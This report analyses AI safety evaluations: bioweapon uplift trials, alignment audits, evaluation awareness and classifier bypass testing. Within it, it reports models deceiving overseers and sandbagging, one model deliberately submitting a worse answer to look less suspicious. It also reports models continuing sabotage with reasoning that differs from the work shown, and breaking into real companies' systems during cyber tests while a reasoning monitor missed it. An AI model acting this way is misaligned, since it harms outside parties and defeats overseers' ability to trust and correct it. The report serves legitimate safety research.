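Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had more influence on a release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for people with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times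 for Opus 4.

Opus 4 was below the 2.8-times uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached its ASL-3 threshold, which covers models that could substantially help people with a basic technical background to obtain or use such weapons. It released Opus 4 with stronger protections and judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

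Anthropic was right to be cautious about Opus 4, because the trial was too small to show that the uplift was below 2.8. The uncertainty in the result depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic did not explain. The intervals below assume nine people per group.

| Model | Uplift | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is already a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times | about 1.2 to 2.5 | about 0.95 to 3.0 |
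| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times | about 1.8 to 3.6 | about 1.4 to 4.4 |

Opus 4 could have been above the limit on either reading. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, could also have been above it on the less favourable reading.

For the upper threshold, Anthropic wrote that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a raw increase of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that 5 times the control group's 25% is 125%. A raw increase of 0.8, or 80 percentage points, would bring the score to 105%. If 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have met either criterion, however useful it was. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, who called the metric "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and added that the company also measures uplift in other ways.

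By April 2026, Anthropic was comparing several models in one trial. It asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 failures for 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 for ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5, which is older still, had averaged only 5.6 failures. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and either that or chance may explain why they did better than the Opus 4.6 group. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures by itself, so the biologists who used it added little or nothing.

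Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, is much larger. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and produced usable plans from 527 participants (the published group sizes add up to 531). Most had taken a relevant college course, but none had a degree in the field. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. Technical and operational experts graded the plans without knowing how people had made them.

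Amazon counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the measure's range, and appeared both in plans made from scratch and in revised plans. Only the results for radiological weapons met this standard. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but neither field showed material uplift, so good advice did not reliably lead to better plans. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, material uplift no longer appeared when the test was repeated.

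Amazon was right to fix a margin in advance. But its rule would not flag a model that helps people start a plan but not revise one, which biases the result towards "no uplift". The comparison of revised plans, on the other hand, could overstate uplift, because no group revised its plans without the model and a second day of work could have improved the scores by itself.

### A trial in a working laboratory

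*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together modeled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in biology.

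The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know whose samples they were testing. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
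|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

Far fewer people completed the core tasks than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions imply that models slightly more than double a novice's chance of success. The interval for the main outcome still includes a doubling, so the trial could not rule out the relative effect it was designed to find.

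The trial provides better evidence about how often novices succeed. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, and the 95% interval for that rate goes up to about 13%. This is fairly good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models would rarely finish such work in eight weeks. The low success rate matters more for a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, while a claim that the model adds no significant risk depends more on the ratio between the groups, which remains very uncertain.

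The models did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with a model than without one, and those with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

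Several things limited how much the models helped. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Results can be very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. Gupta and colleagues list a 2026 trial of such biology tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

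### Expert exercises without a control group

For novel weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on exercises in which every team has the model. In the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of the 16 in a scenario about rare earths said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how novel a small variation was.

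These results all come from teams that had the model, so they don't measure uplift. The participants may be right that they needed it, but they are guessing, because they didn't try the work without it. Such guesses can be unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models helped. An expert who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic also said that a model may seem most helpful in the fields the user knows least, because its errors are hardest to spot there.

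The graders' estimates have a different weakness: they measure how long it would take to reproduce a report, including any useless parts. A model that quickly writes a long, detailed and unworkable plan would be credited with saving many days without bringing anyone closer to a weapon. The estimates also depend heavily on the task. Graders estimated that the work in the June crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5 would take 72.5 days, almost five times the figure for Mythos 5.2, the more capable model.

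A control group would also make the feasibility scores easier to interpret. A 3 out of 10 would be a large improvement if teams without the model scored 0, but if they also scored 3, the model would at most have made teams faster. The low scores are still evidence, even without a control group, that even experts with Mythos 5.2 can't produce a workable plan in 16 hours.

The September exercise for Mythos 5.1 compared teams with different expertise. Two teams had a plant-disease specialist, three had a general microbiologist, and all five used the model. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be true, but the exercise had no teams working without the model to show that there was a gap to overcome. Generalists may do nearly as well as specialists on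 this task even without the model.

### What makes an estimate too high or too low

No trial reproduces a real attempt, and the differences don't all bias the result in the same direction.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on the estimated uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants have little practice with models | Too low | A practised attacker would get more out of the model |
| Participants are less determined than attackers | Probably too low | They may give up before the model's help pays off |
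| The control group also uses AI | Too low, if the baseline is meant to exclude AI | The groups become more alike |
| Almost everyone succeeds, or almost no one | Too low | The model has little room to make a difference |
| Newer models have come out since | Too low for current models | The trial measured weaker ones |
| The organisers supply the laboratory and materials | Too high | Attackers would have to get these themselves |
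| Graders judge plans that nobody carries out | Too high | A plausible plan may fail in practice |
| The trial is short | Either | More time could help either group more |
| The task covers one step of many | Either | It depends on the other steps |

A short trial could underestimate or overestimate uplift. Ho and Berg argue that it may underestimate uplift because a real attempt would last much longer. But if a model mostly saves time, the control group would catch up in a longer trial. Someone who can't finish in 16 hours without a model might finish in a month, and an attacker may have that long.

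A trial of a single step can understate or overstate how much a model helps with a whole attack. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, or 6.25% overall. If a model raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance more than doubles, to 13%, but a trial of any one step would show an increase of only a fifth. If one of the untested steps is impossible for a novice with or without the model, the overall chance stays at zero, and the same trial overstates the danger. The laboratory trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which virology experts consider expensive and hard to do unnoticed.

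Keeping AI out of a control group is becoming harder because search engines now include AI answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns about this and about participants who break the rules. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI for study assistance, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. (If the developer wants to compare its model with today's tools, which include other AI, then a control group without AI makes the uplift too high.)

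The evidence is mixed on whether users' lack of skill limits how much models help them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, which suggests they missed useful help. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Anthropic reduces the problem in its own exercises by pairing biologists with experts in using language models.

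A trial can also fail to show how much a model helps if the task is too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory procedure, leaving little for a model to improve. The paper recommends choosing a procedure that fits an explicit risk model, then adding obstacles such as limited time or mislabelled samples. It also recommends watching how people use the AI, since that can reveal which kinds of help a safeguard should block.

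Hong and colleagues published the results of their laboratory trial in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The models changed during the trial, because GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end, so the result is an average over several models, all of which were out of date within months. By April, Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Its users made about a third fewer critical failures on Anthropic's protocol task than users of Opus 4.6.

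### How to settle what a null result means

Developers tend to treat a small or insignificant uplift as evidence that a model is below a threshold. Their best argument is that writing a plan is easier than carrying out an attack, so a model that barely improves a plan on paper should help even less in a laboratory. Anthropic used this reasoning in 2025 when it called text-based trials much weaker proxies for the real world but kept a similar uplift limit to be conservative. The laboratory trial gives the argument some support, since models that did very well on biology benchmarks did not clearly help novices finish the work.

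Some of the developers' critics think the trials exaggerate the danger because they leave out hands-on skill and laboratory access. Others think the trials are too weak to be reassuring. Ho and Berg, who take both points seriously, found no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections because the evidence couldn't rule this out either.

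*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no third party checked the conclusion. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry, so the result can depend more on which experts were chosen than on the model. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero.

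The critics are right that most of these null results can't establish that a model adds little risk, but a larger trial could. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model and the model has no effect, a trial would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. That is a little over twice the size of the laboratory trial. Ruling out a 50% increase would take about 700 per group, which is probably unaffordable. Researchers could learn more from fewer people if they chose progress through the steps as the main outcome in advance, but they would then have to show that getting further makes a successful attack more likely.

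The comparison missing from Anthropic's expert exercises would take fewer resources to add. Some specialists and generalists would work with the model, and others without it. If generalists did much worse than specialists without the model but about as well with it, the model would be replacing expertise. If both improved by the same amount, it would be speeding up work they could already do. Adding a group that used the previous model would show how much the new one adds, as Anthropic's protocol trial did on a small scale.

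These trials don't fit easily into the weeks before a release. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every model. If each round used the same task and kind of participants, researchers could see how fast uplift was growing, and a developer could use that trend to judge a model released between rounds.

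## Testing for misaligned behaviour when the model may recognise the test

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help. It doesn't measure harm that the model causes on its own, by deceiving its users, breaking rules to finish a job or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Developers test for this misaligned behaviour in an alignment assessment. When a virologist grades a model's answers, it doesn't matter if the model recognises the exam, but a model that recognises an alignment test might behave well during it and differently afterwards.

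Most assessments study how a model behaves. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind avoided the problem of the model recognising the test by arguing that it lacked the ability to scheme.

### How an alignment assessment works

Developers place the model in simulated situations where misbehaving would be easy or useful. In case studies by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models acting as autonomous agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The case studies involved no real customers or companies.

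People can only write so many scenarios, so developers also run automated audits. One AI model, the investigator, invents situations and interacts with the model under test, and another, the grader, scores the transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a more realistic version, in which the investigator could connect the model to real software tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. Because the graders were also Claude models, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves in case one Claude model was overlooking another's misconduct, and saw no sign that this was happening.

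Researchers can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that go with a concept, such as "this is a test", and check whether the model behaves worse when they suppress those patterns.

Before release, staff also use the model for their ordinary work, while other AI models scan the records for misconduct. At Anthropic, researchers then read about 50 suspicious sessions a week. Because the work is real, the model is unlikely to be behaving well in response to a test. But ordinary work is less varied than a set of tests, and may never produce the rare situation in which the model would misbehave.

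### Why the best-behaved model posed the most risk

The April 2026 update on Mythos Preview bases a claim about risk on this evidence. The risk is that a model could use its access inside a powerful organisation, such as Anthropic, to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt such things and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. In the formula for risk, these estimates correspond to the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

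Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released on "essentially every dimension we can measure", but Anthropic thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Staff likewise gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and supervised it less.

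As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 10,000 unsupervised tasks, and staff give it 10,000 such tasks a month. They should expect one incident a month. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it 100,000 tasks a month, they should expect five. A test that measures only the rate per task would show a 50% improvement.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and took reckless steps to get round technical obstacles. In fewer than two in a million of its outputs, it was also dishonest about these steps or tried to make them harder to notice. The severe cases all involved earlier versions, which staff had already used extensively. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. It found no evidence that the model had hidden goals.

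Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It applied this rating both to the risk it adds to that from other developers and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Across six possible routes to harm, it listed 21 reasons to think a route unlikely or containable, and graded 11 of them moderate, 10 weak and none strong. Several weak reasons can make a strong case if they are independent. But two of the reasons, that the model has no inclination to do harm and that monitoring would detect this if it did, recur for every route. If either is wrong, the case is weaker for all six routes.

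### What a clean result proves

An assessment may find no hidden goals because the model has none, because it concealed them, or because the tests never triggered them. Developers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a clean result should reassure them.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned in some hidden way. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned. If the assessment catches 80% of misaligned models, it catches 40, which leaves 10 among the 960 models that pass, or about 1%. If it catches only 20%, 40 misaligned models remain among the 990 that pass, or about 4%. In symbols, with π for the prior probability of misalignment and d for the chance of detecting it:

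P(misaligned | clean result) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

| Probability before testing (invented) | Chance of detection (invented) | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.7% |

The formula assumes that an aligned model always passes. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of misalignment only to the extent that a misaligned model would have been likely to fail. Another ten thousand transcripts add little if a misaligned model that passed the first ten thousand would pass these for the same reason.

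Developers can estimate d by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether their auditors notice. By April, Anthropic had run four such exercises. Its audits found the misaligned models in the first three but missed the one in the latest, which misbehaved only under conditions that neither the audit nor Anthropic's internal use at the time produced. (Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred.)

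If the exercises count as four independent trials with three successes, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 19% to 99%. With a 5% prior, the chance of misalignment after a clean result could then be anywhere from 4% to almost zero. Even this range is generous, because only one of the three successes involved misbehaviour that Anthropic had worked hard to make difficult to find.

Anthropic also thought it would have noticed if Mythos Preview were consistently misaligned, because the model is bad at hiding what it is doing. When testers told it to carry out a covert side task while reasoning at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

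But this evidence comes from tests too, and a model trying to seem harmless might deliberately do badly on them, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic thought sandbagging unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks had changed plausibly from one model to the next, and faking that trend would have taken great precision. But it could not rule sandbagging out, because it had not trained the model specifically to do its best on these tasks. Anthropic was also surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret. In one test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

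A training error weakened the evidence further. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the software that computed Mythos Preview's reward could see the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make the reasoning less useful to auditors. Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected the model.

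### Evidence that models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and recognising one may change how the model behaves. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. Neither model spontaneously sabotaged the research, and neither did the older Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

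The institute also gave the models work in which another model had already begun sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning differed from the work it presented in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the two older models. These situations are artificial, since a model may never inherit half-finished sabotage in real use. But the first test, which found no spontaneous sabotage, did not measure whether models would continue sabotage already under way, and on that measure Mythos Preview was worse than its predecessor.

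When prompted, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. This doesn't show that they do so unprompted, or that they behave differently when they do, but it means UK AISI can't rule out the possibility. In an earlier round of tests, it had also warned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

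Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects behaviour by suppressing Mythos Preview's internal representations of being in one. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic took some reassurance from this, though it had no direct evidence that the method would expose any hidden misalignment, and it had not used the method in its most realistic audits.

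Bayes' rule also limits what the result can show, because the detection chance d concerns misaligned models only. If Mythos Preview is aligned, suppressing its awareness of tests should make little difference, and finding little difference would reveal nothing about how a misaligned model responds to a test. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evaluation awareness undermines an assessment far more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

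Test awareness has since increased. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card barely addresses whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

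A small outside experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a simulated task that invites cheating. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an obvious test would understate Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts on the unlabelled task by a factor of about five, but would be roughly accurate for Fable 5.1.

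### Redwood Research's objection

In April, Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview had no undiscovered tendencies that would make it riskier. Redwood Research objected that current alignment assessments don't strongly support such conclusions. The dispute is about how likely Anthropic's assessment was to catch a misaligned Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's argument requires that it probably would have.

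Redwood thought models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors", meaning based on what one would expect before seeing any test results, and it did not infer that the model was dangerous. In terms of the invented figures, Redwood could accept the 5% and still doubt that the assessment had lowered it to 1%.

Anthropic also relied on a prior based on its earlier models. It believed they were not good enough at concealing misaligned goals to have done so across so much use, and no warning signs had appeared. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

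The April evidence seems to justify Redwood's doubt. The latest planted model had passed the audit, and Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging on the tests meant to show that the model couldn't hide. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview but thought that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations if it arrived at some fairly simple strategies during training.

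The disagreement may not change the decision to release a model whose prior risk is small, but it could for later models. With a prior of 20%, a clean result from an assessment that catches 80% of misaligned models leaves a risk of about 5%, while a clean result from one that catches 20% leaves almost 17%. A developer that has relied on low priors so far can't keep doing so as models become more capable of causing a catastrophe.

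### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. It disclosed three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January. In each case, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

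The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An internal research model eventually realised that the internet was real and stopped.
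- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic initially regarded the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger evidence that the target was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their outputs.

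Evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Here the models instead treated real systems as part of a test, or at least described them that way, and caused damage. An assessment needs to cover both problems.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of the hidden, strategic misalignment that the April update was mainly meant to rule out, but much stronger evidence against the reliability of the assessments. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although all four incidents occurred in the kind of test it regularly runs before a release. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor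 concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Other safeguards did better when Anthropic tested them on the records. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which were not used in the original tests, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not evaluate such assurances while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

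It also rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the experiment can't establish what they would do if they wrongly said that a real system was simulated. Anthropic has added tests of this kind to its pre-release assessment. They make the assessment more likely to catch this failure again, but they provide little evidence about failures nobody has thought of.

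### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had used the same basic rating for almost a year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic repeated that verdict almost word for word for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it rated Mythos 5 very low in June. (The summary of the June system card first said "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" two weeks later.)

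In August Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low". It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Not releasing a model to the public does not remove this risk, because most of the harm Anthropic worries about would start inside the company.

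Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument more formally than the April update. It separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it doesn't, and divides the unknown kind into misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely and misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each is a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

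The report then argues that these terms are small enough. For instance, it considers unknown, severe misalignment across many contexts "very unlikely", and argues that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known kind. The argument relies heavily on the first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If they were good at it, the lack of observed misconduct would be much weaker evidence, and several later claims would also fail. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

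Anthropic concluded from the claims together that the risk was "very low", then raised its estimate to "low" because it had become less certain. This is sensible when an argument might be wrong. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 2% if it is unsound, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsound. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

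Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating but not with all of the reasoning. He pointed out that the overall risk could never have been rated below low, because the report gives that rating to the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as data poisoning. He also rejected the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from widespread undetected misalignment, because misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped the safeguards too. He doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would detect a model behaving badly, because Anthropic had found the intrusions only in a retrospective search after similar events at OpenAI.

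### Alignment risk as a change from an earlier report

A new system card usually relies on an earlier model's risk assessment rather than making the whole argument again. For Opus 5, released on July 24, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Three weeks later, the rating for Fable 5's underlying model rose to low. The comparison therefore no longer supported the same conclusion about Opus 5, although Opus 5 itself had not changed.

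In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the new rating and explained it by reference to the August report. The card for Opus 5.5 likewise says that the risk "remains" low, as the August report had set out. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also presents its alignment risk update as a change from the earlier assessment, or, in Mowshowitz's heading, "as a Delta":

R(Mythos 5.2) = R(August report) + change since then

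This means Anthropic doesn't have to repeat a 186-page report for every model and can focus on what is new. But any error in the August estimate carries over to the result. Anthropic also can't judge the change by test scores alone, because the April update showed that a better-behaved model can pose more risk if staff rely on it more.

The comparison also depends on the tests being as good at catching misalignment in the new model as in the old one. Suppose each model had a 5% prior probability of being misaligned, and the tests had an 80% chance of detecting misalignment in the old model but only a 20% chance in the new one. If both passed every test, the probability of hidden misalignment would be about 1% for the old model and about 4% for the new one. Test awareness rose from 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, but this doesn't establish that the chance of detection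 fell. To rule out a fall, Anthropic would have to estimate how much of the model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, which is the figure cheema wants it to publish.

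## Differences between the model tested and the model in use

A model may behave differently after release because it recognised the tests, or because the developer tested one system and released another. Besides the model's weights, a system includes the computing power used for each answer, the tools available to the model and the safeguards around it. The developer can change all of these without retraining the model, so a test result that was accurate for the tested system can be wrong for the one in use.

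| What can differ | How a sound test result stops applying |
|---|---|
| Model version | Training continues after the test and changes what the model can do or will refuse |
| Computing effort per answer | A system that drafts many answers and keeps the best one solves tasks that a single attempt failed |
| Tools | Web search or specialist software supplies a step the model could not do alone |
| Safeguards | The safeguards that passed the test don't run on every route to the model |
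| Users | Real users try far more things than the testers did, and some are more skilled |
| Later updates | A new version keeps the old version's name and safety conclusion |

Some mismatches are deliberate. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing for Mythos 5 on a helpful-only snapshot, which is less restricted than anything it sells. Such tests can support a claim that the model lacks an ability, because the released system should do no better. But to show that safeguards work, testers have to attack the exact system that users will get.

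In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-deployment tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Tests can overstate or understate the risk. Models that did very well on biology benchmarks did not clearly help novices in the laboratory trial, so the benchmarks overstated the danger. Anthropic's audits did not predict the intrusions during its cybersecurity tests. A developer that doesn't know whether its tests overstate or understate the risk can't correct for the error by adding a margin.

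### One model with two sets of protections

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a test of what it can do without safeguards applies to both. The case for releasing each one is different. The claim that Fable 5 is low-risk depends on its classifiers. Mythos 5 lacks some of these classifiers, so Anthropic has to rely more on its choice of partners and on those partners to keep other people out. If the classifiers or the vetting failed, an attacker would gain access to much of the capability that the tests measured.

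OpenAI made a similar claim in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models of that family as High for both cybersecurity and biology, and says that safeguards adapted to each model "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

Such a claim depends on how dangerous the model is without safeguards, how often the safeguards stop an attacker, and whether they run on every route to the model. The last point is easy to overlook. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of attackers wherever they run, but 2% of attackers come in by a route without classifiers. The share that gets through is

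2% + 98% × 1% ≈ 3%

which is three times what a test of the classifiers would indicate. Attackers who hear of the unprotected route will also switch to it, so their share won't stay at 2%.

### What a failed search for bypasses establishes

Developers can test a classifier on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and count its misses and false alarms. They also pay specialists to look for a bypass, which is a way to get harmful help despite the safeguards. A bypass that works for almost any request is the most serious kind, because once one person finds it, many others can copy it.

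A search may have to get through several layers of safeguards. OpenAI combines refusals the model learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abusive accounts. For GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

Testers who find a bypass know the safeguards can fail, but a search that finds none only limits how easy a bypass can be to find. If specialists search for 1,000 hours without success, the rule of three says the result is compatible with people of their skill finding up to about three bypasses per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spend 100,000 hours after release could find up to about 300. The true rate may be close to zero, but the search was too short to show it.

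The calculation assumes that attackers are as good at finding bypasses as the testers. Testers who know how the safeguards work have an advantage over most attackers, so their failure to find a bypass is more reassuring. The calculation also doesn't account for the developer's ability to repair a bypass when it learns of one. But the testers' search covers only the safeguards running at the time, and it provides no evidence about traffic that never passes through them.

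### Eleven months without biological classifiers

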